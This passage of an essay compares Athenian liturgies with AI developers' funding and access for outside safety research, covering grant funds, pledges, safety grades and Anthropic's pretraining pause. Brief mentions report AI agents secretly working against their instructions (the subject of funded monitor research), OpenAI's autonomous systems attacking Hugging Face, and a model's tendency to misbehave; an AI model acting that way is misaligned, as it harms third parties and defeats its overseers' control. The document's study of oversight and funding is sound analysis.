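Historians long held that Demetrius abolished the choregia to protect rich men's fortunes. Others have since attributed the change to the government before his or to the democracy that replaced him. Ackermann and Sarrazanas (2020), in *The abolition of the liturgical chorēgia and the creation of the agōnothesia*, date the end of the choregia to about 316, early in Demetrius' rule, but do not think his politics explain it. They describe the change as a practical response to new conditions in contests, with broad support. A festival founded in 331, while Athens was still a democracy, had provided a precedent.

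By 307/6 the Athenians were electing an official called an *agonothetes* to run the contests. They now looked for one willing man instead of appointing a sponsor for every chorus. They still relied on rich men's generosity, since in later centuries the holders of such offices often paid much of the cost themselves.

Many historians assumed the trierarchy ended at about the same time. Thomsen argues that it lasted for at least another century, though with a much smaller fleet. His main evidence is an inscription from Rhamnous, a fortress town on the north-east coast of Attica, in which a group of sailors honours a man called Menandros, who was trierarch in 225/4. The text uses the ordinary verb for appointing a trierarch, not the one for electing an official. Menandros served for a year and paid as much as certain officials demanded for the repair of his ship. He also gave the young men oil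 for exercise, made sacrifices and entertained the crew.

This is a single inscription, and one important phrase is damaged. Depending on how editors restore it, the people who demanded the money were either officials in charge of such matters or members of the crew. Another historian, O'Sullivan, thinks that Menandros spent the money voluntarily, because the sailors thanked him for it as a gift. Thomsen replies that sailors normally made requests of their commanders, not demands, and that trierarchs had always had to pay for such repairs. His reading is more natural, and earlier Athenians had also thanked liturgists for meeting their obligations.

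The sailors gave Menandros a gold crown, saying it was to encourage rivalry among future trierarchs. They also excused him from sailing with them again. At least some of the sailors were full-time professionals, and Thomsen suspects that such men had never been keen on serving under a rich amateur.

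## What frontier developers contribute now

The inscription for Menandros names the giver, dates his service and lists what he paid for. No single public record does the same for frontier developers, so a list of their gifts has to draw on scattered announcements, mostly the companies' own, which tend to state what was promised more clearly than what was paid. The announcements also often give one total for several donors.

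### The AI Safety Fund

Developers set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to pay for safety research outside their own laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists the total as "$10 million+". The money came from the Forum's four founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic donors (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn). The Forum does not give each donor's share. If the four companies had supplied $10 million between them, they would have given an average of $2.5 million each, but the philanthropists' contributions probably make the true average lower.

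The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund at first. In April 2024 it began a first round of grants for researchers it had approached to develop new ways of evaluating the capabilities and risks of frontier models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed. This excluded unreleased models, where a dangerous new ability would appear first.

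In late 2024, the fund invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over managing the fund. The donors therefore lost their independent administrator. Representatives of the member firms sit on the board that oversees the Forum, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page.

In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 organisations that had together received more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. Apollo Research, for example, was to build monitors that detect when an AI agent is secretly working against its instructions, and the California Institute of Technology was to look for biological threats that mimic known proteins. The fund chose these projects from more than 100 proposals, so it wasn't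 short of applicants, though some of the rejected proposals may have been poor.

There is no sign that the members ever added to the fund. The Forum gave the total as "$10 million+" in April 2024 and listed the same total and the same eight donors in December 2025. The fund's page still listed both in August 2026. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, but neither is listed as a donor. The plus sign could include a small addition, though a company that gave again would have had good reason to announce it.

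The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", but does not say how much remains. If the total was close to $10 million, the second round took more than half, and the first round and running costs came out of the rest.

### The Alignment Project

The largest disclosed gift of company cash to outside alignment research went to a government programme, the Alignment Project. The UK's AI Security Institute, which studies and tests advanced AI, launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among the first backers, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes both as providing computing power.

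OpenAI and Microsoft joined the UK's AI safety coalition in February 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports £12 million in new money from all sources, which raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million ($7.5 million), nearly half of the increase. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* mentions support from Microsoft but gives no amount.

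The institute received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won grants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money did not influence this process and only allowed the institute to fund more of the projects it had already vetted. The gift resembles a liturgy in one respect, since a public body chose the work and a private donor helped pay for it.

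The project also shows how fragile such funding can be. In February the government promised a second round for the summer. By August the AI Security Institute was telling applicants on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grants. The institute gave no reason, so the change may have been unrelated to the companies.

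### Foundations, shares and dues

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, has promised far more. In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. Some of this would count towards an earlier commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with AI's risks. Most of the $1 billion need not go to AI safety, since it also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes.

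Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* reports that later in the year the OpenAI Foundation was close to completing more than $130 million in resilience grants, covering biosecurity, cybersecurity, young people and the safety of AI models. Zaremba gives no breakdown and names no recipients, but an equal split would give model safety about $32 million, several times as much as the AI Safety Fund has awarded in any known round. In August the Foundation was still advertising for the programme's first grantmaker, who will recommend grants to the board, according to the advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*.

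On paper, Anthropic has made the largest pledge. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value grows by half above a baseline. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so the shares will stay under Anthropic's control until the fund gives something away.

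Anthropic's own example of how the fund might be used concerns workers who lose out because of AI. The company says its safety research belongs in-house because it has commercial as well as public value. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports that the recipients and governance are still undecided. The pledge could provide a huge amount of money for shared safety work, or none.

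Google's and Microsoft's contributions are harder to assess. Both companies gave undisclosed amounts to the AI Safety Fund, and Microsoft also gave an undisclosed amount to the Alignment Project. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that Google places students and fellows on its research teams, and that Microsoft and Meta fund outside research through grants and academic partnerships. Only part of this work concerns safety, so counting all of it could overstate what Google and Microsoft contribute.

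The members also pay for the Forum itself. A copy of its tax return on the data site Siviq shows $2 million in membership dues for the year to June 2024, of which the Forum spent just over half. It spent $202,000 on lawyers, $165,000 on advertising and nothing on grants. The return does not list dues by member. Since four firms had seats on the board and the Forum was owed $500,000 at the end of the year, each firm's dues may have been $500,000, but this is a guess.

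According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a firm can join the Forum only if it shows that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's membership is in effect a list of firms that could afford to fund shared safety work, though it includes only those that chose to apply.

The list below covers the main gifts clearly linked to shared safety work, as well as the two large pledges that might still support it.

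| Date | Giver | Amount and form | Recipient | Who chooses the work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Four developers, four philanthropic donors | Over $10 million, cash | AI Safety Fund | Meridian, then the Forum | Two rounds paid, remainder unspent |
| Year to June 2024 | Forum members | $2 million, dues | Frontier Model Forum | Board of member firms | Paid, apart from $500,000 owed at year-end |
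| July 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic | Computing power | Alignment Project | AI Security Institute | Offered to grantees, use unknown |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | $7.5 million, cash | Alignment Project | AI Security Institute | Committed, grants awarded |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | Undisclosed | Alignment Project | AI Security Institute | Pledged, grants awarded |
| March 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion, all causes | Mostly unnamed | Foundation's board | Planned over a year |
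| Mid-2026 | OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million of grants | Unnamed resilience groups | Foundation's board | Close to final |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | 5 per cent of its shares | Its own public benefit fund | Undecided | Awaiting stockholders' approval |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $2 million, cash | Research network on children's safety | Not stated | Pledged |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Inside access | Four outside assessors | OpenAI and the assessors | Begun |

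The research network in the second-last row will develop shared tools for measuring AI's effects on children, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*.

The companies' published cash contributions total about $21.5 million in just over three years. This figure overstates their giving by counting the whole AI Safety Fund as company money, but it includes only one year of dues and omits all gifts of undisclosed size. It also excludes the OpenAI Foundation, whose resilience grants alone could be six times this total.

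### Gifts in kind

Developers own things that outside researchers cannot easily buy, so counting only cash misses part of what they give. Computing power is the simplest to price. The Alignment Project's launch offer included up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to DIGIT. That figure is the value to researchers, and the provider's cost is probably lower. If running the machines costs 40 pence for each pound of credit and researchers use half the credits, the £5 million offer costs the provider £1 million. When chips are scarce, the cost could be close to the full price, because paying customers would have wanted the same machines.

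Developers also give away evaluation tools. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, free software that uses AI agents to probe other models for bad behaviour. The company had its own reasons to build the tool, so its contribution is mainly publishing it, maintaining it and giving up any advantage from keeping it private.

Companies can also test one another's models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's released models. A rival's engineers have the skills to find faults and a motive to look for them, but they also have a motive to exaggerate, which is one reason publishing the methods matters. The exercise was a pilot between two firms, not a standing arrangement for the industry.

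The Forum's members pool expertise too. By August 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, which anyone can read. It later released a common scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easily people can discover and use it. Without a common scale, two companies might rate the same flaw differently, and one might fix a less serious flaw first.

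In the announcement, executives from five of the six members praised the scale, and Meta supplied no statement. A firm that lent ten engineers would have received the same paragraph there as one that lent a single lawyer. Giving members credit for the threat information they exchange under their 2025 agreement is even harder, because outsiders can see neither the information nor who supplied it.

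Access for independent testers may be the most valuable contribution, but its value depends on the terms. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access". In November the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

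OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to more of its staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. This is a fair answer for a pilot, and access to internal models and training processes is more than most testers get. But the critics have a good point about conversations with staff, because employees know which questions an outsider has failed to ask.

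The main drawback for a company of letting in competent testers is probably the risk of bad publicity and stricter rules, not the expense. NPR mentions a report on how far Anthropic had used AI to speed up its own model development, which led to calls for new regulation. A company can avoid both risks by keeping such testers out.

### How heavy the burden is

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17 billion. The AI Safety Fund's $10 million is about 0.06 per cent of that, or what the company takes in every 80 minutes. But eight donors shared that cost, and they set up the fund in 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, and $10 million was 0.7 per cent of it. Its quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the following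 year, and the fund did not grow to match.

By contrast, if an Athenian's ten-talent estate earned 10 per cent a year, his income would be 6,000 drachmas. A warship at 5,100 drachmas, the average for Lysias's client, would take 85 per cent of that. At a return of 12 per cent it would take 71 per cent, and at 8 per cent it would cost more than he earned. But the law allowed him a two-year rest after each warship. If he took it, he would spend an average of 28 per cent of his income on warships at a 10 per cent return.

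The 85 per cent and the 0.06 per cent do not show that Athenians were over a thousand times more generous, because they are shares of different kinds of income. The landowner's 6,000 drachmas are what remained after he had paid for seed and labour, while Anthropic's $17 billion is its revenue before any costs. After costs, it made an operating loss of $567 million. It therefore had no profit to give a percentage of, though it can still give money that investors have supplied.

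Wealth is a somewhat better basis for comparison. 2 News' *Philanthropy Anthropic* reported in 2026 that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion.

| Payment | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One expensive trierarchy | Ten-talent estate | 8.5 per cent |
| One expensive trierarchy | A year's income at a 10 per cent return | 85 per cent |
| Whole AI Safety Fund, at $10 million | Anthropic's revenue for one quarter | 0.06 per cent |
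| Whole AI Safety Fund, at $10 million | Anthropic's valuation | 0.001 per cent |
| Anthropic's pledged shares, about $48 billion | Anthropic's valuation | 5 per cent |

The valuation reflects what investors expect Anthropic to earn, and the company could not turn it all into cash. Athenian land was also hard to sell quickly, but it was already producing crops.

By this measure, the pledged shares are the only contribution on the scale of a liturgy. Five per cent of a ten-talent estate is 3,000 drachmas, which would have paid for a tragic chorus. The chorus performed that year, whereas Anthropic has promised to set the shares aside but has not yet said what they will fund.

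The comparison shows that developers could multiply their published cash gifts many times with far less strain than a trierarch felt, but not how much they ought to give. The share of wealth that a trierarchy took would come to $82 billion of Anthropic's valuation, and it is hard to see how outside safety researchers could spend that sensibly. The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project together funded fewer than 100 projects in the rounds whose size is known.

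Their other donations follow the same pattern. Anthropic is giving $150 million to a programme that places trained fellows in non-profits to help them use AI, and another $200 million to support displaced workers. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 community organisations, after a similar $50 million fund the year before. Each of these programmes is at least five times as large as the $10 million AI Safety Fund. They may be excellent causes, and they also reach far more people than the Fund does, who might then think better of the donor.

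### What governments and philanthropists pay

Public money and independent philanthropy probably support more of the outside safety work than developers' disclosed cash contributions do. In 2023, when the AI Safety Fund was created, the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. That is more than ten times the fund's stated total, although the taskforce began with wider aims than safety.

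The institute now has over 100 technical staff. At a cautious guess of £100,000 each, they cost £10 million a year, or about $13 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant. On that estimate, a single government spends more on testers and researchers each year than the AI Safety Fund is known to have raised in three years.

The Alignment Project's £27 million also includes money from Canadian and Australian public bodies, British research agencies and several philanthropic funders, but nobody has published a full breakdown. OpenAI's gift is 21 per cent of the total. The rest can't all be counted as government spending, because it includes charitable and company contributions as well as public money.

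The Future of Life Institute, a charity with a tiny fraction of the developers' resources, campaigns and funds work on the dangers of advanced AI and other technologies. Its *2025 Audited Financial Statements* record $26.7 million in grants to other charities that year, more than the $21.5 million that can be traced to the developers since 2023. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the institute also supports policy work and public education, which fall outside shared safety goods.

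### Whether one gift prompts another

If prestige works on developers as it did on Athenian chorus sponsors, a generous gift from one should prompt its rivals to give too. In the five-firm model, however, a firm cuts its own gift by as much as a rival adds. A firm that responds by giving more must therefore have a motive the model leaves out, such as a fear of looking stingy beside its competitor. An increase would be informative if one could show what caused it.

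Timing alone cannot show that developers give in response to their rivals' gifts. Together, OpenAI, its foundation and Anthropic announced about one gift or pledge a month between February and November 2026. Even if the announcements had come at random, there would have been a 63 per cent chance of another following within a month of any given one. Better evidence would be an internal document that cites a rival's gift, or a firm that enlarges a planned donation after its rival announces one. It would also help to find that developers respond to one another's gifts but not to equally large gifts by charities.

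The case of the embedded assessors comes closest. Altman made his promise after Anthropic had promised a similar programme. But both promises also followed the news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack gave OpenAI a strong reason to invite outsiders in even if Anthropic had done nothing. If rivalry did play a part, it seems to have increased what OpenAI promised more than the access it then gave.

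Two other sequences are weaker. WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions* describes Anthropic's $200 million for the economic effects of AI as coming "on the heels" of an OpenAI statement about sharing the gains from the technology. OpenAI made the statement the same week, and a company does not usually design a programme of that size in a few days, so Anthropic had probably already decided on the gift, though it may have hurried the announcement.

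In October, The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported the pledge of shares together with Elon Musk's promise to give every child in America a share of SpaceX. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) notes that the companies were heading towards enormous public offerings. Firms about to sell shares to a suspicious public would all have reason to look generous at the same time, so the offers may not be the bidding contest they resemble.

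Some donors give jointly without visibly competing. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a charity that funds science and mathematics, agreed in October to put $15 million towards mathematicians who evaluate research produced by AI. OpenAI's share is $5 million, a third of the total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Partners who agree on the total in advance may want credit for taking part, but they are not trying to outbid one another.

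The Alignment Project offers slight evidence that rivalry leads developers to contribute, since OpenAI and Microsoft joined seven months after Anthropic and Amazon appeared on its public list of backers. But the British government was also looking for new partners during those months and had a summit at which to announce them, so a direct request could explain the timing just as well. The AI Safety Fund is evidence against rivalry. For three years, any Forum member could probably have become the fund's largest donor for a few million dollars, and none has announced doing so.

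## Who awards prestige for AI safety, and what it rewards

A Forum member that became the AI Safety Fund's largest donor could not be sure that anyone would notice. A generous trierarch had less reason to worry, because the citizens his ship protected also voted on crowns and sat on juries. He could seek both honour and mercy from the same people. An AI developer has at least six audiences, which see and control different things.

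| Audience | What it can see | What it can give or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and recruits | Internal practice, for staff; reputation and published work, for recruits | Their labour |
| Customers | The product, its price and its failures | Revenue |
| Investors | Accounts and announcements | Capital |
| Officials | Company reports, sometimes unreleased models | Contracts, stricter or looser rules |
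| Safety researchers | Papers, tools and, by agreement, models | Expert approval |
| The public | News stories and published grades | Goodwill, support for regulation |

Outside researchers are the best judges of a contribution to shared safety, but they have little money or power to reward it. Customers have the money, but they benefit from a published safety method no matter which firm they buy from, so they have no reason to choose the firm that paid for it.

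Recruits may be the audience that matters most, because developers compete hard for them. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care. Amodei is also describing his own company's success, and the passage doesn't name a practice or a rival that copied it.

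Existing staff know more about the developers than recruits do. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Their request for government help suggests that they did not expect a good reputation to be enough to overcome that pressure.

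### Grading the companies

The most direct attempt to use prestige is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices twice a year. In a two-page summary, the institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

The fourth edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain grades, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth none.

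| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Funding listed for outside safety research | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | Model credits, usually $1,000 each | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | $7.5 million, and credits up to $1,000 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | $5–15 million a year | 40 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | None found | 9 |
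| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | None found | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | None found | 4 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | None found | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | None found | 0 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | None found | 0 |

The scorecard rounds down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by two hundredths of a point. (One passage in the Index gives it the C+ anyway.)

Support for outside safety research counts only a little towards the grade. It is one of four indicators in the existential safety domain, which covers preparations for extreme risks. If the reviewers weighted those four equally, it would make up about 4 per cent of the overall score. On that weighting, if Meta now scores nothing for its support, raising it to an A would lift its overall score from 1.32 to 1.49, which is still a D+. Companies also earn credit under other indicators for publishing safety research and giving outside testers access,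 so their total reward for shared work is somewhat larger.

On the same assumption, answering the institute's survey and endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence would together make up 3.3 per cent. The survey produces useful information, but filling it in costs far less than running a grant programme. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* page lists the statement among the institute's projects, along with a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. As a campaigner for regulation, the institute has some reason to find voluntary safety work inadequate. The outside panel and the published evidence are reasonable protections against this, although the institute still chooses the indicators.

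The evidence on gifts is also incomplete. The Index's entries for outside research leave out both the AI Safety Fund and the computing power Anthropic offered to the Alignment Project, and Amazon and Microsoft do not appear in the Index. A company could therefore make a large gift and get no credit for it from the best-known grader in the field.

The $5–15 million a year from Google DeepMind would be one of the largest regular cash gifts from any developer, and the $21.5 million traced earlier does not include it. But the Index's link for this figure leads to an outside directory of grants, not to Google, so the figure needs better support before anyone adds it to the total.

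It is hard to show that the grades have changed what companies do. Since the winter 2025 edition, Meta's grade has risen, three companies' grades have stayed the same and four have fallen. Some of the falls may be due to indicators the institute has since added for military work and safety incidents. Meta published a more detailed safety framework, its plan for managing severe risks, but the institute notes that several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Those deadlines explain Meta's change at least as well as a wish for a better grade does.

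xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh, did not return the survey for the first time since the Index began. Nobody outside the company knows why. Still, an Athenian who disliked his reputation could not opt out of the jury, whereas a company can stop giving its grader information.

### Promises to the White House

Another test of reputation is whether companies keep their public promises. In 2023 and 2024, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 companies against these commitments.

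They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other firms. Membership helped most of them earn a point for sharing information about risks, but that added only 3.3 percentage points to their scores, too little to explain the gap. Since the Forum admits only firms with the resources for frontier work, its members might well have scored highly without joining.

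All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only two had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and none met the standard for helping citizens understand the technology. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure must be right if their other details are. Eleven companies scored nothing on the three indicators and none scored full marks, so the other five had at most ten of the 48 possible points between them, and an average of 22.9 per cent would require eleven.

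A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. The study measures what outsiders could see, which is all they can reward. It also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this by recommending that companies report what they changed.

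AI companies became less transparent about their models in 2025 after improving the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system weakening before governments have replaced it.

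One reviewer for the Index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still kept the highest grade for its framework, a B−. The other leading companies had retreated too, so Anthropic's lead over them shrank only a little.

### How prestige can misdirect money

Prestige can increase what a company spends on shared safety and still leave the public worse off. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year maintaining free testing software, and each dollar produces $5 of benefit to others. It then notices that new tools get more attention, so it stops maintaining the software and spends $2 million a year launching new tools, which produce $2 of benefit per dollar. Its spending doubles, but the annual benefit falls from $5 million to $4 million. The Princeton experiment could not have detected this problem, because every pair of key presses earned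 money for the charity.

Counting papers creates this kind of incentive. The institute's list of safety research includes tools, code and data, but almost always as part of a paper. An engineer who spends three years fixing a tool after its paper is published adds nothing to the company's count. Reviewers can ignore the count, which is only evidence, but they would have to know about the repairs to credit them.

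A company that looks hard for dangerous behaviour in its models and publishes what it finds gives critics material they would not get from a company that looked less hard. The institute admits that it often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. Expert reviewers can partly correct for this, as they did when they praised Alibaba Cloud for openly reporting its model's tendency to misbehave. People who see only a headline about the misbehaviour are less likely to give the company credit for reporting it.

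Companies can also earn credit for claims that take little effort to make. Four companies in the Index have no safety framework of their own but got slightly better marks for signing commitments written by others. One reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

Agreeing in principle demands even less of a company. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities and described Anthropic's aim of making safety something companies compete on. By the night it was published, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). None of them had to delay anything that day to agree. Their statements may have made a later slowdown easier, but they are weak evidence that any of the companies would accept a slowdown that hurt it.

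### A six-week delay

Anthropic soon made a larger sacrifice by postponing pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly so that the company could improve its security and the alignment of its next model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

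The effect on safety looks much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the 42-day delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues while the big training run is on hold.

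The cost to Anthropic could still be large. If the next model would raise revenue by 5 per cent (an invented figure), a six-week delay would cost about $390 million at the company's third-quarter rate of sales, nearly forty times the size of the AI Safety Fund. The true cost is probably lower, because Anthropic can use the idle chips for other work. Prestige based on cost alone would reward this gesture far too generously.

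Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The rise can't be credited to the delay alone, because the essay announcing it also proposed new laws, and share prices move for many reasons. Even if the delay did raise the share price, it could still be a costly signal, provided that a less careful company would have found it too expensive to copy.

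Here the delay is less convincing. A company whose chips arrived late, or whose researchers had found a technical fault, could announce a delay for the sake of safety and lose nothing. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic did this. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley points to other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But outsiders cannot tell whether the run was ready in November. An assessor inside the company could have confirmed that it was, which would have made the signal much stronger.

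Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they do not independently confirm each other.

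The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's promise so small that he can hardly describe it. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days, and the real delay would probably be shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is volunteering about a sixth to a quarter of what it thinks every company should have to do.

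The best argument for these acts is that other companies may copy them. Lifland values the waiting period partly as practice, since a company that has tried one will know more about how to run a longer one. Officials can also cite it as a working example when another company says waiting is impossible. If Amodei is right about recruits, some will ask Anthropic's rivals why they do not wait.

Mowshowitz, however, argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he thinks are still inadequate. A week is too short to judge whether the norm has changed. If a rival adopted its own waiting period and kept to it after falling behind, that would be good evidence of a change.

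### Who chooses and pays the experts

Outside experts could help people distinguish useful safety work from impressive gestures, but many depend on AI developers for money or access. The Athenian Council, by contrast, could inspect warships without the trierarchs' permission.

Donors can influence research by choosing which topics to support, even when they do not choose the grantees. OpenAI let a public institute choose the Alignment Project grants, which is a good safeguard. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic gives outside researchers model credits for topics it considers a high priority. Those topics may well be sensible, since Anthropic's staff know a lot about which problems are urgent, but researchers who suspect that the company has the wrong priorities will need to find credits elsewhere.

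Payment for testing is more delicate, because a tester may have to tell the client that its product is dangerous. Google DeepMind told the institute that it pays outside evaluators, checks their independence and never makes payment conditional on their conclusions. This protects the fee for the current test but does not guarantee another contract, so a tester that gets most of its income from one developer still has reason to worry about losing its business.

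OpenAI listed the US and British government institutes and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as having no financial ties to it. It did not list Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio, though it said all three had no governance ties to it. OpenAI gives every assessor free use of its models for testing and does not regard this as a financial incentive. That seems fair for credits that assessors can use only for testing. The other companies disclosed less about their relationships with testers.

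Control over publication may matter as much as money. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing, and some findings stay private, in some cases because the testers prefer it. METR published a report after OpenAI had reviewed it, and stated that OpenAI's edits had not changed METR's conclusions. Such a statement is an easy and useful safeguard, as long as testers are free to say otherwise. Google DeepMind writes its own summaries of outside testers' findings and has the final say over them.

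Timing also limits what testers can achieve. OpenAI told the institute that many OpenAI staff were already using the model by the time outside testers finished. The longest continuous access any company reported was between two and three weeks.

A tester with no connection to the developers would be independent but would often learn less. OpenAI gave the British institute prototype safeguards and private details of its monitoring system, including the monitoring models' reasoning. This let the institute look for weaknesses that would have been harder to find from outside. Developers can also supply versions of a model without the usual refusals, which show what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

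Independent testers are also scarce. METR did not directly evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because it lacked the capacity and was already working on a longer pilot with the company. A tester that takes no money from developers still has to pay its staff, so it can stay independent only if someone else funds it.

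## Adding compulsion: appointed duties, conditional pledges, dues and levies

Developers could pay for independent testers without controlling them if someone else decided how much each firm owed and could make it pay. Athens did this through appointments and fines, and through a war tax whose rate the Assembly set. The table compares four ways to do something similar with AI companies.

| Design | Who sets the amount | Who must pay | What happens to a refuser | Who controls the money |
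|---|---|---|---|---|
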